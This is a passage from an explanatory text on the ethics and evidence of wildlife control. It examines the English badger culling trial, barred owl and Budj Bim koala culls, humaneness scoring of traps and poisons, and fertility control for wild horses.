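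Their test also ignores how the animals die. If 500 deer survive with or without the cull, 500 also die in both cases, but with the cull 300 of them are shot instead of starving. That may be a large gain in welfare, and Varner gives this sort of reason for therapeutic hunting. A rights theorist would object that about 150 of the deer that were shot would otherwise have lived.

### The badger trial

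Most culls of native animals benefit people or other species. In England, people killed badgers to protect cattle from bovine tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that the two species pass to each other. When cattle in a herd test positive, which officials call a breakdown, the farmer must send the infected animals to slaughter and can't freely sell the others.

The Randomised Badger Culling Trial, which began in 1998, tested whether killing badgers reduces tuberculosis in cattle. *Impacts of widespread badger culling on cattle tuberculosis* (Donnelly, Wei and colleagues, 2007) describes 30 areas of about 100 square kilometres each, in ten matched groups of three. In one area of each group, staff trapped and shot badgers everywhere they had permission, roughly once a year. In another, they culled only near infected herds, and in the third they didn't cull. The assignment of areas to these treatments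 was random in all but one group.

Culling badgers near infected cattle herds appeared to increase the number of tuberculosis breakdowns in herds by 27 per cent, according to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fourth Report*, and the government stopped it early. With widespread culling, breakdowns were 23.2 per cent lower inside the culled areas than in the unculled ones (95 per cent interval 12.4 to 32.7). On land up to 2 kilometres outside the culled areas, they were 24.5 per cent higher, though the interval runs from 0.6 per cent lower to 56 per cent higher. The trial's scientists attributed the rise to "perturbation", in which culling breaks up badger groups and the survivors range further, infecting more badgers and cattle.

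These two percentages nearly cancel out. A circle of 100 square kilometres has a radius of about 5.64 kilometres, and a 2-kilometre ring around it covers about 83.5 square kilometres. If herds are equally dense and equally at risk in both, the net gain is

0.232 × 100 − 0.245 × 83.5 ≈ 2.7.

Donnelly and colleagues assumed 1.25 herds per square kilometre and 8 breakdowns per 100 herds a year. On those assumptions, ten such culls would prevent 116 breakdowns over five years and cause 102, a net reduction of 14. The net effect of each cull is to prevent about as much disease as would normally occur in 2.7 of the 183.5 square kilometres, or 1.5 per cent of the area.

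A larger cull does better because the culled area grows faster than the area of the ring around it. The table applies the same assumptions to a single circular cull.

| Area culled (km²) | Breakdowns prevented in 5 years | Breakdowns caused outside | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.5 | 6.3 | −2.8 |
| 100 | 11.6 | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| 300 | 34.8 | 16.6 | 18.2 |
| 1,000 | 116.0 | 29.0 | 87.0 |

On these figures, a cull breaks even at about 80 square kilometres. But the percentages are uncertain, and the trial's scientists calculated that a cull would have to cover 455 square kilometres to be 95 per cent sure of a benefit, or 265 if culling works better far from the boundary.

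The Independent Scientific Group on Cattle TB, which oversaw Britain's badger culling trial, concluded that culling "cannot meaningfully contribute" to controlling the disease, partly because it would cost more than it saved. A few weeks later Sir David King, the government's chief scientific adviser, took a more favourable view of culling based on the same data. He left out the first year, arguing that cattle take time to show a change, and his group didn't consider whether culling was worth the money. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what a cull has to achieve, which further analysis of the trial could not have settled.

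### Reanalysing the trial

Later critics doubted that culling had any benefit. The original team had used its statistical model to estimate how strongly breakdowns depend on the number of herds. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2024), in *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle*, instead assumed that, other things being equal, doubling the number of herds doubles the number of breakdowns, and they found no effect. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), two of whom had worked on the trial, ran a range of models in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling* and again found a high probability of harm on neighbouring land. In the first part of their re-evaluation, they point out that the trial's statisticians had fixed their methods before collecting the data, which makes it less likely that they picked a model for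 its result. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, replied that the analysis should also include breakdowns not confirmed by post-mortem or laboratory culture.

The government asked a panel of experts to update its 2018 review of the evidence. In *Bovine TB strategy review update*, Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025) agreed with the critics that rates are a more natural measure than counts, but thought the model should then estimate the odds of a breakdown. They estimated the benefit inside culled areas at 17 per cent (interval 3 to 30), compared with 19 per cent (interval 6 to 29) in the first published analysis, in 2006. They concluded that the trial provides some evidence for culling, but weaker evidence than people had thought.

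A small change of this kind can reverse the result. If culling reduces breakdowns by 17 per cent inside the culled area and still increases them by 24.5 per cent outside, a cull of 100 square kilometres causes more breakdowns than it prevents, and the break-even area rises to about 140 square kilometres. The estimates cover somewhat different periods, so this is only a rough check, but it shows that the margin was small.

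### The national cull and its end

From 2013, groups of farmers obtained licences to cull badgers over much larger areas, increasingly by shooting them at night. They killed 247,278 badgers across almost 33,000 square kilometres. A 2024 analysis of 52 areas found that tuberculosis breakdowns in cattle herds fell by 56 per cent where culling took place, relative to unculled areas. But from 2017 the government also required a more sensitive blood test for infected herds in the culled areas, which led to the slaughter of an estimated 19,580 more cattle by 2021. Godfray and colleagues say nobody can separate the two effects statistically. They still think culling probably helped, because breakdowns had begun to fall before the blood test became compulsory.

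Genetic studies of the bacterium support part of that conclusion. At a site in Gloucestershire, badgers infected cattle about ten times as often as cattle infected badgers, and across the trial areas they did so about twice as often. At a site in Northern Ireland, infection passed mostly from cattle to badgers. In all three studies, cattle caught the disease from other cattle more often than from badgers, which limits how much even a perfect badger cull could reduce the disease in cattle.

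In one Cumbrian outbreak of bovine tuberculosis, only 11.1 per cent of the 369 badgers killed in 2018 tested positive. The laboratory found no infection in the other 328 or so, so most of the badgers killed were probably healthy. In a trial in County Down, vets instead tested trapped badgers, killed those that tested positive and vaccinated the rest, and the share of infected badgers fell from 14 to 2 per cent. The test they used detects about 70 per cent of infected badgers and gives a false positive for about 3 per cent of healthy ones. When 14 per cent of badgers are infected, testing 1,000 would lead vets to kill about 98 infected animals and 26 healthy ones. When only 2 per cent are infected, they would kill about 14 infected animals and 29 healthy ones. A programme like this ought to switch to vaccination alone before infection falls that low.

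England has now stopped culling badgers to control bovine TB. Webb's *Cull plea issued as bTB licences expire* (2026) reported that culling had ceased in 20 of the 21 licensed areas. In June 2026 the minister Eagle said in *Bovine TB Control in England* that the licensing agency would revoke the last licence, in Cumbria. Defra's *Government bid to make England TB-free by 2038* (2026) announced in November that nobody had culled a badger for the disease that year, and that new herd breakdowns had fallen by a fifth in 12 months. However, FarmingUK's *New bovine TB strategy adopted as 20,000 cattle slaughtered in a year* (2026) reports that cattle slaughter for the disease rose by 4 per cent in the High Risk Area.

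It is too early to treat the fall in breakdowns as proof that culling was unnecessary, though opponents of culling may do so. According to *The Duration of the Effects of Repeated Widespread Badger Culling on Cattle*, the benefit inside the trial areas was still detectable about three and a half years after the last cull. Where shooting ended in autumn 2025, the full effect of stopping may not show until about 2029.

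### Shooting barred owls to save spotted owls

The US government wants to shoot barred owls on the Pacific coast to protect northern spotted owls, a threatened subspecies that lives in old forests. Barred owls are larger and push spotted owls out of their territories. They come from eastern North America and spread west during the twentieth century, perhaps because settlers planted trees and suppressed fires on the Great Plains. They are native to the continent but new to these forests, and nobody is sure how far people are responsible for their spread, so a rule based on origin does not clearly settle whether to cull them.

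The evidence that removal works is much better for barred owls than for badgers. David Wiens and colleagues shot 2,485 barred owls in parts of five study areas in Washington, Oregon and California, and compared those parts with similar forest where they left the owls alone. In 2021 they reported that spotted owls declined by 0.2 per cent a year with removal and by 12.1 per cent a year without it. If those rates continued for ten years, 100 spotted owls would fall to 98 with removal and 28 without it.

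In 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan that lets trained shooters kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years. Animal welfare groups sued. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to overturn the plan. The plan does not require anyone to pay for the shooting.

A holist can defend the barred owl cull fairly easily, since barred owls are common and the spotted owl may otherwise vanish from most of its range. The cull is one of the hardest programmes to accept for someone who counts each animal's life. Shooters might kill hundreds of thousands of owls for the sake of a few thousand, and they would have to continue indefinitely because barred owls keep arriving from surrounding forest. Treves and colleagues' test does not help here, because the owls that benefit belong to another species.

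### The koalas of Budj Bim

The Victorian government gave a different kind of reason for shooting koalas in Budj Bim National Park in 2025. It held that the koalas themselves would be better off dead. Lightning started a fire in the park on 10 March. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Minister for Environment response to petitions 652 and 689* (2025), the fire burned about 2,200 hectares, including much of the manna gum that koalas prefer to eat. Teams on the ground and in the air assessed 2,219 koalas and judged 48 per cent of them affected by the fire. In May, a member told the Parliament of Victoria that shooters in the air and on the ground had killed more than 1,000 koalas. Another member later told it that the shooting from helicopters lasted from 2 to 25 April.

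DEECA, the department responsible, said in *Wildlife welfare emergency response following fire at Budj Bim National Park* that most of the affected koalas were in places too dangerous for ground crews to reach in time. It also put out food, but no koalas came to it.

Even Bekoff accepts some mercy killing, so the dispute is mostly over whether these koalas were hurt badly enough to justify it. Victoria's criteria, as the New England Times describes them, include burns to more than 15 per cent of the body, lost digits, blindness, and pneumonia from smoke. Staff must also promptly check the pouches of dead females for young. Pneumonia seems very hard to diagnose from a helicopter. Wood Central's *Victoria Had No Choice but to Cull Koalas in Fire-Ravaged National Park* (2025) reports that the department confirmed almost 90 per cent of the koalas were shot without first being examined by anyone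 on the ground, and that staff couldn't reach the bodies afterwards to look for joeys.

Shooters killed about 1,065 koalas. If one in ten was wrongly judged to be dying, about 100 of them might have recovered. Someone who cares most about suffering could accept that, because the other 900 or so would otherwise have died of burns and hunger. But the argument depends on the error rate, and nobody can estimate that rate without examining a sample of the bodies. A team that can't reach every carcass could still lower a vet to examine a few dozen, if the ground is safe enough, and stop shooting if too many had been healthy.

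The secrecy made this worse, because the public learned of the operation while it was under way and had little chance to question it. In February 2026 the environment minister said the department had received six freedom of information requests about the shooting and was still processing them (Dimopoulos, 2026).

WWF-Australia asks the government to better manage the koalas and the blue gum plantations near the park. Koalas move into the plantations, breed, and lose their homes when companies fell the trees. If this is why the park held so many koalas, an earlier decision about forestry could have left fewer of them in the path of the fire. This doesn't help the person in the helicopter decide what to do, but it is a good reason to judge the government on the ten years before the fire as well as the month after it.

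### What a model must show before anyone culls

A prediction that badger numbers or disease will rise doesn't show that killing badgers would help. Showing that requires a prediction of what would happen without the cull, and the past figures used to train the model can easily make that prediction wrong.

Suppose breakdowns fall from 20 to 10 per 100 herds in a culled area, and from 16 to 12 in similar areas without a cull. Without the cull, breakdowns in the culled area would probably also have fallen by a quarter, to about 15. The cull can therefore explain only the drop from 15 to 10, a reduction of a third rather than a half. That estimate is too high if the culled area also got better cattle testing. Managers also tend to cull after an unusually bad year, which is usually followed by a better one whatever they do.

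Errors can also hide a benefit of culling. A 2022 study compared all culled land with all unculled land and found no effect. Godfray and colleagues object that it grouped areas in their first year of culling with areas where farmers had culled for several years, even though the effect takes time to build up.

Before a prediction can support a cull, the people who built the model should be able to show the following.

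1. It predicts the harm that the cull is meant to reduce. For badgers this is breakdowns in cattle, and a forecast of badger numbers is no substitute.
2. It compares the cull with doing nothing and with the best non-lethal option. In one model that Godfray and colleagues cite, culling cut breakdowns by 18 per cent over ten years and vaccinating badgers cut them by 11. The case for killing then rests on the 7 points between them.
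3. It includes what the survivors do. A model without perturbation would have predicted that even a 30-square-kilometre badger cull reduces disease, when on the trial's figures it does the opposite.
4. It works in places and years that it has never seen, both with and without culling. A model fitted to Gloucestershire could be badly wrong in Northern Ireland, where the disease mostly moves from cattle to badgers.
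5. It gives a range of results, including how often the cull does worse than nothing. An average gain of 1.5 per cent means little if a third of the plausible outcomes are losses.
6. It states how many animals people would kill, and for how many years, so that those who reject the trade can see what it is.

Few models will pass all six at first, because nobody has the data. Managers can collect the data by starting a cull in only some of the suitable areas, chosen at random, and comparing them with the rest. They can seldom afford to start everywhere at once anyway. If the areas without a cull do just as well, managers don't need to extend the cull to them.

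## Comparing control methods by how much they make animals suffer

Under the Vancouver principles, a manager who has decided to kill animals should choose the method that predictably does the least harm. That requires a way to compare, for example, a night in a cage with a slow poisoning. Sharp and Saunders (2011), in *A model for assessing the relative humaneness of pest animal control methods*, explain how a panel of experts can score almost any method, lethal or not. An Australian panel used the model for 60 assessments covering 12 kinds of animal, and panels in New Zealand and Britain have used it since.

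### How the scoring works

The score has two parts. Part A covers what happens to the animal before the action that kills it. Part B covers the killing itself, until the animal permanently loses consciousness and can no longer suffer. A method that doesn't kill gets only a Part A score.

For Part A, the panel looks at five "domains" of welfare, which David Mellor and C. S. W. Reid first set out in 1994 for animals in experiments:

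1. food and water
2. the environment, such as heat and cold
3. injury, disease and loss of bodily function
4. restrictions on behaviour, such as being unable to escape
5. mental state, including fear, pain, thirst and distress.

The panel grades the worst impact in each domain as none, mild, moderate, severe or extreme. For injuries, a lost toe is moderate, a broken lower leg is severe, and fractures in more than one limb are extreme. The overall grade is usually the fifth domain's grade, because welfare depends on what the animal experiences and the other four domains are mostly evidence of that. The panel then estimates how long the impact lasts.

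For Part B, the panel grades the suffering on the same five levels and estimates how long the animal takes to lose consciousness, not counting any time after it eats poison when it still feels normal. Sharp and Saunders use numbers for Part A and letters for Part B, but their two tables are otherwise identical, so one table can show both.

| Severity | Seconds | Minutes | Hours | Days | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
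| None | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A | 1 / A |
| Mild | 2 / B | 3 / C | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F |
| Moderate | 3 / C | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G |
| Severe | 4 / D | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G | 8 / H |
| Extreme | 5 / E | 6 / F | 7 / G | 8 / H | 8 / H |

Below the top score, one step up in severity counts as much as one step up in duration. Mild suffering for days, moderate suffering for hours and extreme suffering for seconds all score 5. This weighting is a value judgement, and someone who thinks extreme pain is different in kind from milder pain would draw up a different table.

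### Scoring a trapped dog

The published worksheet for wild dogs shows how this works in practice. A padded trap catches a dog by the foot, and someone comes within 24 hours and shoots it in the head. Beausoleil, Baker and Sharp (2022), in *Scientific Assessment of the Welfare of Trapped Mammals*, list the panel's grades:

- Food and water: mild, because the dog goes without for up to a day.
- Environment: mild, assuming fair weather and a trap set in the shade.
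- Injury: mild to moderate. Most dogs have small cuts, but some dislocate a joint or damage their teeth.
- Behaviour: moderate, because the dog struggles and its stress hormones are high.
- Mental state: moderate, from fear, frustration and pain.

The overall grade is therefore moderate. The impact lasts for hours, which gives a Part A score of 5. A well-placed shot causes no suffering, but the dog is distressed when a person walks up to it. This suffering is mild and lasts seconds, which scores a B, so the full score is 5B.

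Where nobody can check the traps daily, some trappers tie a cloth soaked in strychnine to the trap's jaws for the dog to chew. The panel judged this to cause extreme suffering for hours, so the score becomes 5G. According to the worksheet, some dogs never chew the cloth and may remain in the trap much longer.

### How the methods for feral cats compare

The panel's scores for feral cats are below. The score for PAPP, a poison that starves the brain of oxygen, comes from a later assessment in PestSmart's *Feral cat baiting with PAPP worksheet* (2020).

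| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Shooting in the head | 1A |
| Shooting in the chest | 1C |
| PAPP bait | 1C–D |
| Cage trap, then shooting | 4B |
| Cage trap, then lethal injection | 4D |
| Padded foot-hold trap | 5B |
| Cage trap, transport, then shooting | 5B |
| Cage trap, transport, then lethal injection | 5D |

In a presentation on these scores, Evans (2022) names the head shot as the most humane method and cage trapping, followed by transport and lethal injection, as the least. A wild cat caught this way has to endure the trap, the journey, a stranger's approach and a jab, and then waits about 15 minutes for the sedative to work.

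Those two methods are easy to place because one is best on both parts and the other is at least as bad as every other method on both. The methods in the middle of the table are harder to place. A cat that eats PAPP (1C–D) has no bad experience beforehand but a worse death than a cat that is trapped and shot (4B). Sharp and Saunders give no rule for trading the number against the letter, so a manager who prefers either method to the other has to give their own reason.

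Common methods of controlling other species can score very differently. For rats and mice, a snap trap scores 1B, poisons that stop blood from clotting score 1F–G, and a glue board followed by a blow to the head scores 6B.

### Ranking the possum poisons

Beausoleil, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic approach to evaluating and ranking the relative animal welfare impacts*, compared seven poisons used on possums in New Zealand. Six experts used the five domains to grade the poisoning itself on the number scale, so their 4 is equivalent to an Australian D and their 6 to an F. The details below come from an earlier report on the same work, MAF Biosecurity New Zealand's *How humane are our pest control tools?* (2010). Confidence scores run from 0, where the experts had evidence only from human cases, to 3.

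| Poison | Severity | Duration | Median grade (range) | Confidence in grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyanide | Moderate | Minutes | 4 (3.5–4) | 2 |
| Zinc phosphide | Severe | Hours | 6 (6–7) | 3 |
| 1080 | Severe | Hours | 6 (5–7) | 1 |
| Phosphorus | Severe | Hours | 6 (5–7) | 1 |
| Pindone | Severe | Days to weeks | 7.5 (7–8) | 1 |
| Brodifacoum | Severe to extreme | Days to weeks | 8 (7–8) | 3 |
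| Cholecalciferol | Extreme | Days | 8 (7–8) | 2 |

Cyanide ranks best because a possum loses consciousness within minutes, after a short period of breathlessness. Pindone and brodifacoum stop blood from clotting, and the animal can be weak and in pain for days before it dies. The panel's low confidence about 1080 affects its exact grade more than its rank. The six panel members gave it grades from 5 to 7, while the highest grade for cyanide was below 5 and the lowest for the three worst poisons was 7.

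The New Zealand panel also graded 1080 for other animals the poison killed on Rakiura. Rodents got 6 and feral cats 6.5, compared with 5.5 for cats poisoned with PAPP, though again the experts had little confidence in the data. They had no direct data for deer. The effects looked milder in deer, but the panel warned that deer may show less of what they feel. So the figures are little help in judging how much the deer on Rakiura suffered, and those were the deaths that surprised people most.

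### Is an animal conscious while 1080 convulses it?

An animal that eats 1080 seems normal at first, while its body converts the poison into a compound that cuts off its cells' energy supply. A fox then retches, cries out and runs wildly before it collapses and convulses. In one experiment, foxes first showed signs an average of about four hours after eating the bait and died about an hour and a half later.

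People who consider the poison 1080 humane mostly argue that the convulsing animal is unconscious and so feels no pain. Sherley, writing at the animal welfare charity RSPCA Australia, objects in *Is sodium fluoroacetate (1080) a humane poison?* (2007) that other observers have described animals that were aware during seizures or lucid between them. Sherley criticises earlier authors for considering little except pain, and concludes that 1080 is not humane. L. E. Twigg and R. W. Parker replied in 2010 that the time an animal takes to die is a poor guide to its suffering. They added that 1080 disrupts the nervous system, including some pain receptors, which makes poisoned animals' behaviour hard to interpret.

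Human patients can describe what they felt, but their reports conflict. A man who inhaled the powder in the 1940s remembered no pain before he passed out. In a study of 38 poisonings in China, about three-quarters of the patients had nausea or vomiting, and some had abdominal pain or extreme anxiety.

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment that Kate Littin and colleagues published in 2009. They repeatedly tested the responses of nine possums that had eaten a lethal dose, from when the animals lay down until just before they died. The possums stopped reacting to a threat about three hours before death, but only two stopped responding to handling before they died. Some lost a response and then regained it. Littin's team concluded that the possums lost consciousness only near death, though they were probably less aware for some time before. The responses to handling don't prove that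 the possums were in pain, but they make hours of deep unconsciousness unlikely.

The answer may make little difference to the score. In a second group of possums, which nobody handled, abnormal postures began 1 hour 50 minutes after the meal and loss of coordination at 3 hours 37 minutes. If a possum felt nothing after losing coordination, it would still have been ill for nearly two hours, so the duration would still be "hours". An expert might lower the severity from severe to moderate, which would reduce the grade from 6 to 5. Until someone records brain activity before, during and after the convulsions, Sharp and Saunders's own rule applies, which is to assume that the animal suffers when there is doubt about severe suffering.

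### Testing kill traps

New Zealand tests kill traps separately, under a guideline from its National Animal Welfare Advisory Committee (NAWAC). According to a 2010 description by MAF Biosecurity New Zealand, a trap passed for a given species if it made 10 out of 10 animals, or 13 out of 15, irreversibly unconscious within three minutes. Testers judged an animal unconscious when it lost its blink reflex.

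Each result applies to a specific combination of trap and species. The Warrior trap passed for possums but failed for ferrets. The DOC 150, 200 and 250 traps all passed for stoats, while two models of the Fenn trap failed. The Timms trap failed for both possums and ferrets. A trap that uses AI to identify its target needs the same test, because identifying the animal doesn't make the trap strike any faster.

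Tests on only 10 or 15 animals leave a lot of doubt about how a trap performs. A trap that leaves one animal in five conscious after three minutes would still make at least 13 out of 15 unconscious within that time in about 40 per cent of tests, and ten out of ten in about 11 per cent. A manager who wants to know how a trap performs over thousands of kills should treat a pass as preliminary and keep recording how the trap strikes.

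A pass also doesn't distinguish a trap that takes five seconds from one that takes 170. In Sharp and Saunders's table, extreme suffering for minutes scores F, the same as severe suffering for hours. The New Zealand panel chose not to score kill traps with Sharp and Saunders's model because it feared a second rating would confuse people, so managers can't look up a 1080 bait and a kill trap on one New Zealand scale.

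The International Organisation for Standardisation published a test method for killing traps in 1999 and a separate one for traps that hold an animal alive. Time to unconsciousness would be the wrong measure for live traps, which are not meant to kill an animal but can injure or exhaust it.

### How people misread the scores

The scores only rank methods. A method that scores 6 is worse than one that scores 4, but not one and a half times as bad. Beausoleil and colleagues warned in 2022 against claims that one trap is "twice as bad" as another. For the same reason, the scores are unsuitable as a measure of suffering in a planner's objective function. The estimates of severity and duration behind them would be a better starting point.

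The 2022 paper also says that science can't settle whether a trap that causes moderate pain for days is preferable to one that causes extreme breathlessness for hours. Yet the first scores 6 in the table and the second scores 7, so anyone who relies on the scores has already accepted an answer. When the scores are this close, a manager should look at the grades themselves and ignore the one-point difference.

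Scores are also based on best practice, which people may not follow. Animals left too long in live traps can die of thirst or exposure, and a badly set kill trap can hold an injured animal without killing it. The New Zealand panel assumed that every animal ate a lethal dose. When Littin's team gave eight possums a dose meant to be survivable, all eight became ill and one died. Beausoleil and colleagues suggest scoring likely mistakes as well as the ideal case.

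The grades also depend on who is on the panel. Of the eight standing members of the Australian panel, one came from an animal welfare charity, and most worked for government agencies or pest research bodies. When the panel assessed the shooting of horses from helicopters, one invited expert graded some domains higher than the rest did, and the worksheet gives the majority's grades. Beausoleil and colleagues want panels to include animal welfare scientists as well as people who carry out the control work, and to publish how confident they are in their grades. A better panel would still only rank methods, because Sharp and Saunders treat the need for control as "a given".

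### The animals outside the score

Sharp and Saunders tell panels to consider what happens to most animals, so a small number of terrible deaths may hardly affect a score. For example, the Australian panel scored shooting deer in the head 3A, with no suffering in the killing itself. But estimates for deer stalkers suggest that 2 per cent of deer escape wounded and 7 per cent take between two and 15 minutes to die. If each wounded deer that escapes suffers for three days, the 20 that escape out of every 1,000 suffer for a total of 1,440 hours, an average of nearly an hour and a half for each of the 1,000.

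Wounding rates also vary widely with the shooter and the conditions. In a study of impala shot at night, 93 per cent died instantly from the first shot and none escaped wounded. After shooters in helicopters killed 606 horses in an Australian national park in 2000, someone found another horse still alive more than a week later with two bullets in it.

The scores also omit dependent young. The worksheets for trapping cats and dogs explicitly cover only the trapped animal. If a trapper kills a nursing cat and can't find her kittens, they may starve over several days, but the score stays at 4B. A manager can reduce this harm by avoiding the breeding season, as the Australian procedure for poisoning foxes requires.

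The scores also leave out animals the method wasn't meant to affect, unless a panel assesses them separately. And a score for each animal doesn't show how many animals die. A successful eradication can kill fewer possums in the long run than sustained control. But if the eradication uses a grade-6 poison and the control uses a grade-4 method, comparing the total suffering requires knowing how many grade-4 deaths are as bad as one grade-6 death, which ranks can't show.

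Besides the score, a manager comparing methods needs to know at least how many target animals and how many other animals each method will kill, how many will escape injured, and how many young will be left behind.

### What cameras and collars could measure

The panels worked from captive trials, veterinary reports, human poisonings and their own experience, not from automated measurements in the field. Field data can be quite different. The possums that Littin's team left alone died after an average of about 11.5 hours, but in a 2009 field experiment by I. Yockney and D. Anderson, poisoned possums took 5 to 94 hours to die, with an average of 30. A spread that wide suggests that one grade covers very different deaths, although time to death isn't the same as time spent suffering.

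Software could collect this kind of evidence from many more animals. A camera beside a kill trap could record where the bar strikes and how long the animal keeps moving. Motion sensors in a collar could show whether an animal is walking, convulsing or lying still. Video from a helicopter could show how many shots each animal took and how long it stayed on its feet. Such records would include the worst cases, which an expert's estimate for the typical animal leaves out.

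The main difficulty is that none of these signs shows when an animal loses consciousness. Littin's possums lay down hours before they died and most still responded to touch, so software that treated collapse as loss of consciousness would have made 1080 look much kinder than it is. Movement can make a method look crueler than it is, because an unconscious animal may keep twitching. Before anyone relies on video, researchers would have to film animals while testing their reflexes or recording their brain activity, then check which visible signs match those results. Some animals would have to die under observation, which needs its own justification, and that is easier to give for a method that people will use on hundreds of thousands of animals than for one they are about to abandon.

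Some animals will also die off camera. The analyst should keep them in the data, recorded as alive when last seen. Otherwise the average will come mainly from animals that collapsed quickly near the bait.

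## Managing numbers without killing: fertility control and deterrence

Managers can sometimes avoid killing animals by preventing births or by keeping the animals away from whatever they damage. Fertility control lowers a population's birth rate with vaccines, drugs or surgery, and people tend to like the idea. *Fertility Control for Wildlife* (Massei, 2023) cites a survey of 3,758 people in which 63 per cent supported contraception for Britain's grey squirrels, and traditional lethal methods were the least acceptable option. The main drawback of fertility control is that it's slow.

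### How the contraceptives work

PZP (porcine zona pellucida) is the most widely used contraceptive for wild horses. The zona pellucida is a layer of proteins around a mammal's egg, and sperm have to attach to it. Manufacturers extract the proteins from pig ovaries and mix them with a substance that strengthens the immune response. An injected mare makes antibodies that bind to her own eggs and block sperm. PZP works in many hoofed mammals but not in rodents or wild pigs. The standard version needs two doses at least two weeks apart and then one a year. Longer-lasting versions have reduced births for two to four years in some trials, but researchers had less success when they tried to repeat one of these results in three other areas.

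GonaCon, the other main vaccine, makes the immune system attack the hormone that triggers sex hormone production. It therefore works in both sexes, and treated animals stop showing sexual behaviour. A single injection kept 11 of 12 captive wild boar sows infertile for at least four to six years. Horses respond less to one dose, but a second dose four years later left 84 to 100 per cent of mares infertile for the next three years.

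Neither vaccine harms an existing pregnancy, but both can cause swellings or abscesses where the needle went in. GonaCon has also caused limping in some fox squirrels and deformed antlers in male deer. *Reimmunization increases contraceptive effectiveness of gonadotropin-releasing hormone vaccine (GonaCon-Equine) in free-ranging horses* found inflammation at the injection site but no harmful changes in behaviour during the breeding season.

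Mares treated with PZP usually keep cycling, so they may come into season repeatedly without conceiving. On Shackleford Banks in North Carolina, treated mares cycled outside the breeding season and were less faithful to their band's stallion, according to Nuñez, Adelman and colleagues (2017), in *Lingering effects of contraception management on feral mare (Equus caballus) fertility*. The National Park Service suspended the programme in 2010 because some mares stayed less fertile after repeated doses, as *Laissez-Faire Stallions* recounts. PZP can also stop the ovaries working, as it did in four of nine donkeys in *Efficacy and Safety of Native and Recombinant Zona Pellucida Immunocontraceptive Vaccines*. Claims that the vaccine is harmless and reversible should therefore specify the species and the number of doses.

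Both vaccines have to be injected, which means catching or darting each animal. Bait can reach far more animals, but the available products are for rodents and birds:

- ContraPest, a liquid for rats, stops sperm from maturing and reduces the number of eggs released. Captive rats had to drink it daily for at least 50 days to stay infertile for about three breeding rounds. Massei found no published results for its use alone on free-living rats.
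- EP-1 combines two synthetic hormones, and in several rodent species about a week of feeding is enough. Males may need longer, so *Effects of Fertility-Limiting Hormones Quinestrol and Levonorgestrel on Bait Intake* fed the same hormones to female Nile grass rats for seven days and to males for 14. The hormones might also affect animals that eat the rodents.
- Nicarbazin, for pigeons, damages the membrane between the white and the yolk of an egg, so that no embryo develops. The birds have to eat it continuously before and during laying.

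Surgical sterilisation is permanent, but every animal has to be caught, anaesthetised and operated on. Sterilising males usually achieves little in species like horses, because one fertile stallion can father foals with many mares.

### How many births a programme has to prevent

Let *s* be the share of animals that survive each year, *b* the number of births per animal without treatment, and *c* the share of those births that the programme prevents. Each year the population is multiplied by

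*s* + *b*(1 − *c*).

Suppose 95 per cent of horses survive each year and births add 25 per cent. Without treatment the herd grows by 20 per cent a year. It stops growing when

0.95 + 0.25(1 − *c*) = 1, which gives *c* = 0.8.

| Share of births prevented | Yearly change | 1,000 horses after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | +20% | 6,192 |
| 50% | +7.5% | 2,061 |
| 80% | None | 1,000 |
| 90% | −2.5% | 776 |
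| 100% | −5% | 599 |

Fertility control reduces a herd more slowly than culling does. Even if no mare foaled again, the herd would take about 13 and a half years to halve, and the surviving horses would keep grazing during that time.

Because some doses fail, the team has to treat a larger share of mares than the share of births it wants to prevent. If the vaccine prevents 90 per cent of births among treated mares, the team has to treat 89 per cent of all mares (0.8 ÷ 0.9) to prevent 80 per cent of births.

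The threshold also depends on survival, since *c* = 1 − (1 − *s*)/*b*. Mares that don't bear foals can live longer, and if yearly survival rises from 95 to 97 per cent, the programme has to prevent 88 per cent of births. A contraceptive that helps mares live longer therefore makes their numbers harder to control. If survival stays at 95 per cent but half the foals die before they are a year old, births add only 12.5 per cent to the population each year, and the threshold falls to 60 per cent.

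Massei expects long-lived species to be easier to manage, because a smaller share of them has to be infertile at any time. In a hypothetical rodent population, 10 per cent of animals survive each year and births add nine young per animal. Contraception would have to prevent 90 per cent of births to keep numbers stable, in a population that is almost entirely new each year. But if it prevented all births, numbers would fall by 90 per cent in one year, faster than any horse programme could achieve.

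These calculations assume that untreated animals breed as before. They may raise more young when there is less competition for food, and untreated female mice and rabbits did become more productive. The increase didn't cancel out the effect of treatment when researchers had made 60 to 80 per cent of the females infertile. Infertile animals can also limit breeding by taking up space and food that would otherwise support it.

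### Results from wild horses and elephants

The largest test of darting is on Nevada's Virginia Range, where about 3,500 horses live on roughly 121,000 hectares. *Immunocontraceptive Efficacy of Native Porcine Zona Pellucida (pZP) Treatment* (Schulman, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) reports the first four years of the current PZP programme, which began in April 2019. A team of 18 volunteer darters and 21 record-keepers vaccinated 50 per cent of the mature mares in the first year and 64 per cent in the fourth. By then, nearly three quarters had received at least one dose.

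The number of foals fell from 488 in 2020 to 205 in 2022, a drop of 58 per cent, and the share of mature mares conceiving fell from about a third to a tenth. Yet the number of females fell by only about 10 per cent from its peak in 2021. With ordinary foal survival, the herd should still have been growing. The herd probably shrank because many foals die on this range, partly from predation. Observers recorded 129 foal deaths in 2022, against 205 births.

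Observers recorded 200 foal deaths in 2020, so by 2022 the programme may have been preventing the births of dozens of foals a year that would have died young. An animal advocate could count this as a gain even if the herd never shrank.

Only 1.3 per cent of vaccinations in 2022 led to a visible abscess, though distant observers will miss small ones. The study had no untreated comparison herd, the observers found more horses as they learned the terrain, and two of its four authors work for the charity that runs the programme. The study is good evidence that volunteers can reach most mares across a large area, but weaker evidence about how much of the decline the vaccine caused.

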